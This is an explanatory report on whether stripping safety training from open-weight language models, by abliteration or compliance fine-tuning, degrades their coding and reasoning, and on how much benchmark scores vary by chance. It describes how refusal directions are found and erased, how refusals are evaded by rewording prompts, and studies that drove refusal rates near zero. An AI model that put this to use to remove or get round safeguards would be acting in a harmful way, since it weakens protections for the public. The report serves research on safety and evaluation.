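# Does removing safety training weaken a model's coding and reasoning, and how far can vendors' benchmark scores be trusted?

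## What safety training is, and what a benchmark score measures

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. A refusal is a reply that declines a task for a safety or policy reason, so trying the task and failing doesn't count as one. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and outsiders can then alter a copy so that it refuses far less or not at all. Many such copies are in circulation, and people disagree about whether they still program and reason as well as the original models.

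Most of the evidence consists of scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Many of these scores come from vendors, meaning the companies or people who make, modify or sell the model being tested. To interpret a score, readers need to know roughly how developers build a model, where its refusals come from, and how much a score can vary by chance.

### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network's output misses its target, and a finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of these numbers. The file holds both the ability to write a sorting function and the tendency to refuse a request for malware. There is no separate set of rules for refusals, so removing them might damage something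 else.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training starts with pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language, code and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text a user supplies, so it makes a poor assistant. The training that follows is called post-training.

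Instruction training usually comes first. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers, and often then show it pairs of answers with the better one marked. Reasoning training then teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning models have essentially the same structure as ordinary chat models and are developed from them. They differ in their extra training, much of which now relies on rewards that a simple program can compute, such as by checking whether an answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Safety training adds harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them.

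*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI made a model with 32 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly a weight). Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with roughly 47 days spent on pretraining and its extensions and 9 on all of post-training. Time spent is a poor guide to influence, so the short post-training period doesn't mean that safety training is a thin layer that can be removed without affecting the rest of the model.

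*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmark scores after each of four training stages for an 8-billion-parameter model from a Swiss public research project. The model was trained first on supervised examples, then by reinforcement learning on about 349,000 prompts, mostly mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. The third stage was preference training on about 243,000 prompts. The fourth took two hours and used 8,354 safety prompts to bring the model's answers closer to the project's published charter. The average score over 37 benchmarks was 47.3% after the supervised examples, 49.3% after reinforcement learning, 54.8% after preference training and 55.0% after the safety stage. Nearly all the gain therefore came before the dedicated safety stage, although the preference training also included some safety prompts. Over the last two stages, the model also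 became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A model's safety can also improve at one stage of training and weaken at a later one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave substantive help with harmful requests at each published stage, as judged by another model. On the SORRY-Bench requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. It had almost no safety training, and presumably the rate was not higher because many of its other answers were useless. Training on supervised examples lowered the instruction-tuned branch's rate to 3.0%. Preference training raised it again, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. The finished reasoning model's rate was 7.6%. On a second set of requests, AILuminate, the instruction-tuned branch's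 unsafe rate roughly doubled between the supervised stage and the end of training, from 4.8% to 9.8%. A developer can evidently weaken refusals unintentionally while training for something else.

A model with its refusals removed keeps its instruction and reasoning training, so it is not the same as a base model or an earlier version of itself, and a base model's scores can't replace testing it.

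### Three ways a refusal can disappear

Only someone who holds the weights can change them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders use a closed-weight model by sending requests to the developer's servers, and they can adjust it only as far as the developer's services allow. Olmo 3 and Apertus are open-weight models whose training data and code are also public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

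Talk of a model "without safeguards" runs together three things that have little in common technically.

**Removing refusals from the weights** produces a different model. Abliteration edits some of the weights directly, without further training. Further training uses new examples in which the model complies, until compliance replaces refusal. The amount of refusal that remains can vary. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied the same editing methods to older and newer releases from several model families. After one class of methods, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point (pp) lower than its predecessor's to 37 pp higher.

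**Evading refusals with prompts** means rewording a request, or breaking it into smaller steps, to get an answer the model would otherwise have declined to give. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses the next user who asks plainly.

**Switching off a safeguard classifier** also leaves the model's weights unchanged. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that screens requests and can block them or reroute them to a weaker model. It is part of the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models inside it. With the classifier off, the same model receives more of the requests.

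Safety training can be removed only by changing the model's weights, and only such a change can raise or lower the model's own ability. If a score changes after someone rewrites the prompt, the new wording may have helped or hindered the answer. If it changes after someone turns off a classifier, that is probably because tasks the classifier used to block now reach the model.

Refusal rates also shift with ordinary settings, so a drop in refusals doesn't prove that anyone changed the model's weights. Latif and colleagues tested four small Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on, keeping each model's weights the same. With reasoning on, the unsafe rate rose at every size. It rose most in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8%.

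### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a grader, the rule or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. For code it is often pass@1, the share solved on a single attempt. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tasks. It supplies the prompts and tools, sets the step limits and collects the answers. Changing the harness alone can change the score.

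These are the tests that come up most often in arguments about refusal removal and vendors' claims:

| Test | Tasks | What the grader checks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, many at undergraduate level, in subjects from chemistry to law | The chosen option | About 14,000 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems told as short stories | The final number | About 1,300 |
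| AIME | Mathematics from an American high-school competition | The final whole number | 30 a year |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | The chosen option | 198 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions to write from a description | Whether the code passes its tests | 164 |
| SWE-bench | Real problems reported in public software projects, which the model must fix | Whether the project's tests pass | 500 in the "Verified" version |
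| Terminal-Bench | Practical jobs at a computer's command line | Whether tests of the result pass | Fewer than 100 |

A grader of this kind scores only the output. Wrong answers and refusals score zero, and a correct answer in the wrong format may too. Xu and colleagues encountered the format problem when they tested EuroVLM, another project's image-reading model, on multiple-choice questions about diagrams. It answered about three quarters of the questions in prose instead of giving the option letter, and scored 15.8%. A more tolerant grader gave the same replies 64.3%.

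Removing refusals can change a model's score without changing its skill or knowledge. The score can rise if the original model declined some tasks that the altered copy attempts, or fall if the alteration disrupts how the model formats its answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also let a model score well on problems it could not otherwise have solved.

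### How far a score moves by chance

The 164 problems in HumanEval stand in for all the small programming problems that somebody might have set. A different 164 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of that wobble, the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on HumanEval, p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by HumanEval's 164 tasks gives 0.00098, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.031, or 3.1 pp. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74% to about 86%. The same score has a standard error of 1.8 pp on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 7.3 pp on a single year's 30 AIME questions, so a one-run AIME score is weak evidence of small differences.

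The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model's HumanEval score rose from 83.2% to 85.5% between preference training and the end of the safety stage. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a rise that small could easily be due to chance. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 44.6% to 41.4%. The full version of MATH has 5,000 questions. If Xu and colleagues used all of them, the drop is about three times the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance.

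The formula tends to understate the standard error because it assumes that the questions are independent, and they often are not. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

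Error bars also don't account for changes in test conditions. In their comparison with rival models, Xu and colleagues list a second HumanEval score, 68.8%, for the same finished 8-billion-parameter model. Their two MMLU scores agree to within 0.1 pp, as do their two GSM8K scores. But the two HumanEval scores differ by nearly 17 pp on the same 164 problems, which is far too much to be chance, so the harness or the grading probably differed.

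### Why paired comparisons see more

A comparison of two models' scores includes the noise in both. Two HumanEval scores near 80% must differ by about 9 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A real loss of 4 points, which a working programmer might well notice, would go undetected in such a comparison.

A paired comparison does better by giving both models the same tasks and counting the tasks on which they differ. If the set happens to be hard, it is hard for both, and that part of the luck cancels. Suppose an original model solves 131 of the 164 problems and its refusal-removed copy solves 123, a gap of 4.9 pp. From the totals alone, nobody could say whether the copy is worse. Now go through the problems one at a time:

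- If the copy failed 9 problems that the original solved, and solved 1 that the original failed, the loss is probably real. Were gains and losses equally likely, so uneven a split would turn up only about 2% of the time.
- If the copy failed 24 that the original solved, and solved 16 that the original failed, the gap is still 8 problems, but chance would produce one at least that large about 27% of the time.

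Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test. Young uses it on refusals, comparing models on the same 972 harmful prompts.

How much pairing helps depends on the models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance in a score: which questions the benchmark includes and which answer the model gives on a particular run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the second. For typical pairs of models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are similar, and a model and its refusal-removed copy should usually be very similar. The method needs task-by-task results for both models, ideally from one harness, so headline percentages from two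 separate announcements are not enough.

### What is in dispute

Some people hold that removing safety training leaves a model's coding and reasoning almost intact. Others report damage, particularly to reasoning, though it is unclear how much of that damage is an error in the testing. A third view is that safety training may itself have reduced the model's capability, a loss known as the safety tax, and that removing it might restore some of that capability. The most direct evidence on these questions comes from comparing an original model with its altered copy.

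The other dispute is over how far to trust a vendor's scores, for both altered and unaltered models. A vendor typically picks the harness, decides which results to publish, and has an interest in high scores, though the scores may still be accurate. An independent re-run, done by someone who neither makes nor sells the model, can check them, but a different harness can give a different score even when neither side has made a mistake.

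## The case that capability survives almost intact

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows about code and mathematics, so safety training has to add only the refusals. If refusal depends on a small part of the model that its other skills don't use, someone could remove that part without weakening those skills.

### One direction among thousands

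A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its internal state for each token is a long list of numbers, and every layer uses the list and adds to its values. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the list has 4,096 numbers. It marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. Researchers had already found directions that track sentiment, topic and truth.

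In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model's internal state, they found a direction that tracks refusal. Erasing it made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Because the effect runs both ways, the direction seems to cause refusals, not just accompany them. The researchers then built the erasure into the weights, which is the original form of abliteration.

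Erasing a direction deletes the part of the state that lies along it and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, just as setting a point's height to zero doesn't change its position across the floor of a room. Here the state loses one of its 4,096 dimensions. A request for a sorting function should produce a state with very little in the refusal direction, so the later layers that deal with syntax or arithmetic should receive nearly the same numbers as before.

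This geometric argument can't settle on its own how much a model loses, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for unrelated concepts can therefore overlap, and erasing one may disturb another. A small disturbance can also grow. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) treats GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, as especially sensitive because one bad intermediate step can spoil the final answer.

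Arditi and colleagues therefore ran six benchmarks on every original model and its altered copy. The table gives percentage scores for three of them, with the original model's score first. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.1 → 43.0 | 30.0 → 29.7 | 41.7 → 37.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
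| Qwen 14B | 65.9 → 66.1 | 60.3 → 59.3 | 52.9 → 50.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 → 36.8 | 11.1 → 10.8 | 45.8 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 45.3 → 41.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 → 53.6 | 35.6 → 35.3 | 44.0 → 42.6 |
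| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

The average loss was 0.5 pp on MMLU and 0.8 pp on GSM8K. On the three benchmarks left out of the table, which cover science questions and common sense, the average change was 0.3 pp or less. None of the six benchmarks tests coding.

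Qwen 7B is the clearest exception, losing 6.3 pp on GSM8K, more than three times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. Without it, the average GSM8K loss shrinks to 0.3 pp. Arditi and colleagues also counted Yi 34B's small drops on MMLU and a common-sense test as more than noise. GSM8K scores fell in 10 of the 13 models, which hints at a slight general loss, though most individual drops are too small to distinguish from noise.

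TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Some of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that these resemble questions a model would refuse. They note that Yang and colleagues saw the same drop in 2023 after removing refusals by further training. Removing refusals therefore also seems to make models somewhat more likely to repeat falsehoods.

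### How small and how separate

If refusal takes up one dimension among thousands, erasing that direction should do about as little harm as erasing a random one. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tests this on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 MMLU questions. Erasing a random direction changed scores by at most 0.6 percentage points. Erasing the refusal direction changed the scores of five models by at most 0.7 points. The sixth, Qwen3 32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while random erasure left it at 74.8%. With 1,000 questions, that drop is about one standard error, so it may be chance. However, the models answered with a single letter, so the test could not have detected damage that builds up over a long solution.

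Researchers can also measure how much of a model is devoted to refusal by counting the weights responsible for it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares a base model's weights with those of its instruction-tuned successor and searches for the part of the difference responsible for refusal but not for general ability. Resetting the selected weights to their base values removed refusals about as well as rival methods did. This took 2% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter model and 1% in an 8-billion-parameter model, though that 1% is still 80 million weights. Young cites earlier work that put the safety-critical share at about 3%.

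A model's ability to recognise harm also seems partly separate from its tendency to refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines chat models after further training on harmless data. One general set of instructions and answers weakened refusal in all 21 copies trained on it, and the typical copy complied with harmful requests 22 percentage points more often than before. Yet a simple test on the model's internal state could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits the view that refusal is a thin addition, although it doesn't directly show that coding or mathematical ability survives.

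A single direction probably doesn't fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds, including those made because a request is unsafe, because it is too vague, or because the model lacks an ability. It finds a distinct direction for each kind. Pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how readily it refused, but erasing them left other refusal components in place. Capability could still survive if refusal uses only a few dimensions and code and mathematics mostly use others.

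### Forty-two altered copies

The main current evidence is Young's November 2026 study, which includes the coding tests that Arditi and colleagues left out. Young took an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models, and removed refusals from each of the ten originals by four or five methods. That made 42 altered copies. Young ran five benchmarks on the originals and the copies:

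- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU on which the models wrote out their working (1,000 questions)
- GSM8K (500 problems)
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer (541 prompts)
- HumanEval (164 problems)
- MBPP, another set of short Python problems (500)

The 42 copies lost about 0.5 percentage points on average across the five benchmarks. Individual copies' average changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

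The next table shows reasoning and code scores separately. Each cell gives the original model's score in per cent and, in brackets, the range of percentage-point changes among its copies.

| Original model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) | 71.1 (−1.2 to 0.0) | 89.6 (−4.9 to +0.6) | 77.6 (−1.0 to +0.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) | 79.6 (−1.1 to 0.0) | 97.6 (−3.7 to −0.6) | 80.8 (−1.6 to −0.2) |
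| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 (−2.2 to −0.2) | 42.8 (−0.5 to +2.5) | 76.2 (−1.2 to +0.6) | 69.6 (−1.0 to +0.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.6 (−0.2 to +0.4) | 85.6 (−0.4 to +0.5) | 92.7 (−6.7 to −1.8) | 71.4 (−8.4 to −1.4) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 88.8 (−0.8 to −0.2) | 52.6 (−0.7 to −0.3) | 61.0 (−3.7 to −1.2) | 44.0 (−13.2 to 0.0) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.2 (−0.6 to +1.2) | 64.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) | 87.2 (+1.2 to +4.9) | 71.4 (−1.4 to 0.0) |
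| Mistral Small 2409 (22B) | 88.2 (−4.0 to −0.2) | 56.2 (−4.7 to +0.4) | 76.2 (−1.8 to +0.6) | 62.6 (−4.6 to −0.2) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 93.6 (−1.0 to +0.4) | 64.8 (−1.4 to +0.1) | 87.2 (+0.6 to +2.4) | 70.6 (−1.0 to +0.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 (−1.8 to +1.0) | 59.5 (−1.7 to +1.0) | 84.8 (−1.2 to +2.4) | 63.2 (0.0 to +1.6) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.8 (−1.6 to +0.8) | 70.6 (−1.9 to −0.2) | 79.9 (−0.6 to +3.0) | 62.6 (−1.4 to −0.8) |

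Reasoning scores fell only slightly across the 42 copies, by an average of 0.2 percentage points (pp) on GSM8K and 0.6 pp on MMLU-Pro. IFEval scores fell by 0.2 pp.

On the two coding tests, average scores fell by only 0.3 pp for HumanEval but 1.3 pp for MBPP. A few large drops account for much of the MBPP average. The median loss was 0.9 pp, but five copies lost more than 4 pp. The largest drop was in a copy of OLMo 2 32B, which fell from 44.0% to 30.8%. That is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The same copy lost 0.3 pp or less on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, so testing only arithmetic and knowledge would have missed the damage.

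There is probably a small general loss too. On each of MBPP and MMLU-Pro, the copies of nine of the ten originals scored lower on average than the original did. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time on any one benchmark. GSM8K and HumanEval showed no such pattern, as the copies' average score on each fell for six originals and rose for four.

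If capability survives because the edit changes few dimensions, broader edits should do more damage, and in Young's results they did. The ten copies made with a method that alters the weights in many more dimensions lost an average of 1.2 pp over the five benchmarks, against 0.3 pp for the 32 copies made with narrower edits. But the broader method also removed more refusals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

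The 42 copies still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, against 80.2% for the originals, and one copy refused about as often as its original. The copies might therefore have kept their abilities because they had kept many of their refusals. Young's tests of eight refusal-removed models that other people had already published are good evidence against this explanation. Those models refused only 6.4% of the harmful prompts on average, and their mean capability scores stayed within 1 pp of the originals'. The mean can hide offsetting changes. One public copy of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, lost 2.4 pp on HumanEval and 2.2 pp on MBPP but gained 1.4 pp on GSM8K.

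### The quality figure that modifiers quote

People who publish refusal-removed models often quote a low "divergence" from the original as a sign of quality. At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Divergence measures how much the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's, and it is zero when they are identical.

The usual figure covers only the first token of each answer, averaged over a set of harmless requests. It is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to write anything further. Young compared it with a measure that covers whole responses. The original model first answered 350 harmless prompts. Young then calculated how probable each token of those answers was under the original and under the altered copy:

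D = average of ( log p<sub>original</sub> − log p<sub>altered</sub> )

The average covers all the tokens in the answers. D ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 across the 42 altered copies. The copy with the lowest D gave a typical token of the original model's answer about 0.4% less probability than the original did, and the copy with the highest D gave it about 24% less.

Young then checked whether either figure correlated with capability loss, using a rank correlation, which measures how closely one ranking follows another on a scale from −1 to +1. Across 56 altered models, including some repeat runs and separate control edits, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with capability change (−0.03). Divergence over whole responses had a correlation of −0.48, meaning that models that had drifted further tended to lose more capability.

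One control edit, which is not among the 42 copies, shows that a model can pass the limit on first-token divergence and still lose much of its coding ability. The edit was a variant of one method, adjusted for the way some models rescale their internal signals. On Gemma 4 31B its first-token divergence was 0.061, below the limit of 0.1 that Young set for every edit. Yet the model lost 53.0 pp on HumanEval, 33.6 pp on MBPP and 21.4 pp on average over the five benchmarks. The published changes imply that its GSM8K score hardly moved. The divergence over whole responses was 0.128, against 0.007 for the unadjusted version of the same method. On OLMo 2 32B the adjusted edit lowered scores by 8.1 pp on average, but on two other models no benchmark score changed by more than chance would explain.

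This is likely because an answer to a coding problem may open with "Here" or "To" whether or not the program that follows works, and a mistake in the fifteenth line can't show up in the first token.

The near-zero correlation covers only edits with a first-token divergence of 0.1 or less, because Young had already discarded the rest. A relationship is harder to detect in such a narrow range, so a very large first-token divergence may still be a warning sign. Divergence over whole responses is also only a rough guide, and neither measure can replace running the benchmarks. The copy with the highest whole-response divergence, 0.279, lost about 2.2 pp on average, far less than the control edit with less than half its divergence.

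### Removing refusals by further training

Published accounts of removing safeguards by further training mostly describe little or no damage to capability, even though further training can change many more weights than abliteration does. *Badllama 3* (2024) concludes that standard training methods removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models "without compromising performance". It also calls its benchmarking of one of the methods brittle and lists reproducible evaluations as future work, so this is an early claim that needed checking.

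A stronger case comes from OpenAI, which knew how to train the model it tested, its own open-weight gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company gave the model additional training that rewarded it for complying. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the paper states that this kind of training can maintain capability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test. This shows what a skilled team can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about the many copies that hobbyists train, because careless training can damage a model whatever the training is for.

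*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that research on safety and further training often neglects capability. It also finds that further training can make a model write incoherently, which makes automatic safety judges unreliable. Researchers who count only refusals could therefore mistake an incoherent model for a compliant one.

### What single runs of short tests can miss

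Most of these results come from one run of each test. Young puts the standard error of a single score at 0.7 to 3.9 pp, depending on the benchmark, and treats differences of 1 to 2 pp as noise. HumanEval, the smallest of the five tests, is the noisiest. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a paper about making models forget chosen information, reports a drop on HumanEval from 45.1% to 41.5%. The drop is six problems, or 0.67 standard errors, which is too small to be good evidence of a loss of coding skill.

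Chance can also produce a pattern that looks consistent. All four copies of Olmo 3.1 32B scored higher on HumanEval than the original, by 1.2 to 4.9 pp. Young compared all four with the same run of the original, so if the original happened to do badly on a few problems, every copy would appear to have gained, even if removing refusals had not improved the model's programming.

The edits themselves vary from run to run. Young repeated the ten edits of the two smallest models, changing little except the random starting point. The copies' refusal rates on harmful prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. Young made each of the 32 larger copies only once, so a score for one of them describes that copy but is weaker evidence about the method.

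Young tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and warns that the results may not carry over to larger models or to mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but those models date from 2024 and earlier. Abilities that only the largest current models have could be more fragile, and these tests would not have detected it.

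Some of the tests are also too easy for the models taking them. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B answer more than 96% of the GSM8K problems correctly. A copy that had become worse at hard mathematics might still solve nearly all of them, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the copy can still do harder work.

Young's models also answered with their reasoning mode switched off. The scores are good evidence about writing short functions, school arithmetic and exam questions. They can't rule out the losses that other researchers report in reasoning models, or damage that appears only when an agent works through a long task.

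## The case that removal damages reasoning, and how much of the loss is a testing error

Young ran the November 2026 tests with the models' reasoning mode off, and some researchers expect removal to do more damage with it on. They argue that a reasoning model decides whether to refuse in the same written reasoning it uses to solve problems, so an edit aimed at refusal may disturb both. They also argue that a slight rise in errors, harmless in a short answer, can ruin a long solution. Others reply that much of the reported damage comes from how people ran the tests.

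### Refusal inside the working

A chat model with no reasoning mode has to commit to refusing or complying by the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model could do so at any point in its reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for that point in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Two were models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1, and the others were Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

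The researchers collected 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate stretches of reasoning, then five answers from each stretch. Answers from the same stretch varied much less than answers across all five, which indicates that whether the model refused was not already settled before it began to reason. In gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning determined the outcome almost completely. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that refusal in reasoning models depends on the written reasoning as well as on a direction in the model's internal state.

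The way these models were trained makes some entanglement between refusal and reasoning plausible. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its safety policies in its chain of thought. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for its two small models, so they presumably learned to refuse from the same 800,000 or so examples they learned to reason from.

However, a refusal can depend on the model's written reasoning without using the same mechanisms as mathematics. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts where the reasoning decided whether the model refused. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. That looks more like a habit triggered by wording than like deliberation, and a habit might be easier to remove without damaging other abilities.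 In gpt-oss-20b the outcome was determined more gradually, so the entanglement argument fits that model better.

### How small errors could add up

Suppose that a solution takes n steps, that every step has to be right, and that each has a chance e of going wrong. The chance of a sound solution is then

P = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

If removing refusals adds one error per thousand steps, the model would still solve a five-step school problem 99.5% of the time, other errors aside, but a 200-step competition problem only 82% of the time. A model could therefore keep nearly the same GSM8K score while solving almost a fifth fewer hard mathematics problems.

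The formula assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests that assumption by disturbing models' reasoning partway through, and finds that they mostly recover. Expressions of doubt seem central to recovery. If a model corrected nine errors in ten, the 200-step solution in the example would succeed 98% of the time.

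Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the reasoning, by contrast, shortened it, suppressed expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy.

Removing refusals could therefore hurt a reasoning model by causing more errors, slowing its recovery from them, or making it less likely to express doubt about its answers. There is a little evidence for the last. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and refusal-removed versions of two models predict share prices and then write a sentence arguing against their own prediction. In these sentences, the rate of uncertainty words per 100 words was lower after refusals were removed, falling from 3.7 to 2.7 for the Gemma model and from 3.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen model. But the sentences were not mathematical working, so it is only a guess that refusal-removed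 models also catch fewer of their own mistakes.

### Four reasoning models before and after

Yamaguchi and colleagues then erased the refusal direction from their four models. On 487 test prompts, gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5%. The other three models' rates fell from between 30% and 60% to below 8%.

The researchers then ran three benchmarks on each model before and after the edit: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini, a shortened collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. The altered model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%.

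The paper plots each model's scores with error bars of one standard error but doesn't list the numbers. The number of questions on each test gives a rough idea of whether a loss could be chance. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the difference between two single-run scores near 60% has a standard error of about 5 pp. A fall from 60% to 57% could therefore easily be chance, though chance is very unlikely to explain a fall to 42%. On AIME's 30 questions, the same 18-point fall between single runs would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

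Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, and that pattern is more persuasive than any one comparison. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all three tests of a model use the same edit, so one poorly made edit could produce three of the ten losses.

Some of the damage is probably real, but it may be specific to these edits. The researchers chose each edit for how well it removed refusals and how often the answers stayed complete and coherent. They did not tune it to protect mathematical ability, and a gentler edit might have done less damage. OpenAI trained away gpt-oss's refusals while maintaining its ability on GPQA, so refusal and scientific reasoning seem separable in this family of models, even if erasing one direction is too crude a way to separate them.

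Some of the lower scores may also come from models reaching the tests' length limit before they gave an answer. On a set of harmful prompts that all four original models refused, the originals' reasoning was cut off between 0.3% and 2.4% of the time. With the kind of edit used for the benchmarks, the range was 2.4% to 4.1%. With a second version of the edit, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 39.9% of the time, and some of its reasoning looped endlessly or turned to gibberish. AIME problems usually take more reasoning than harmful requests, so the share of unfinished answers may have been higher on the benchmarks. The paper reports that share only for the harmful prompts, so it is unclear how many of the lost points came from wrong answers and how many from missing ones.

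### The same model, edited differently

Some of the largest reported losses come from Young's earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, which covers models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of these models, it gives percentage scores on GSM8K before and after removal by three methods.

| Model | Original | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
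| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The average change was −0.13 pp with method B, −0.28 pp with method C and −7.81 pp with method A. Most of method A's average loss comes from 01.AI's model Yi-1.5-9B, which lost 18.8 pp, or more than a quarter of its correct answers. That drop is about ten standard errors of the difference, too large to be due to chance. The same copy lost only 1.6 pp on MMLU.

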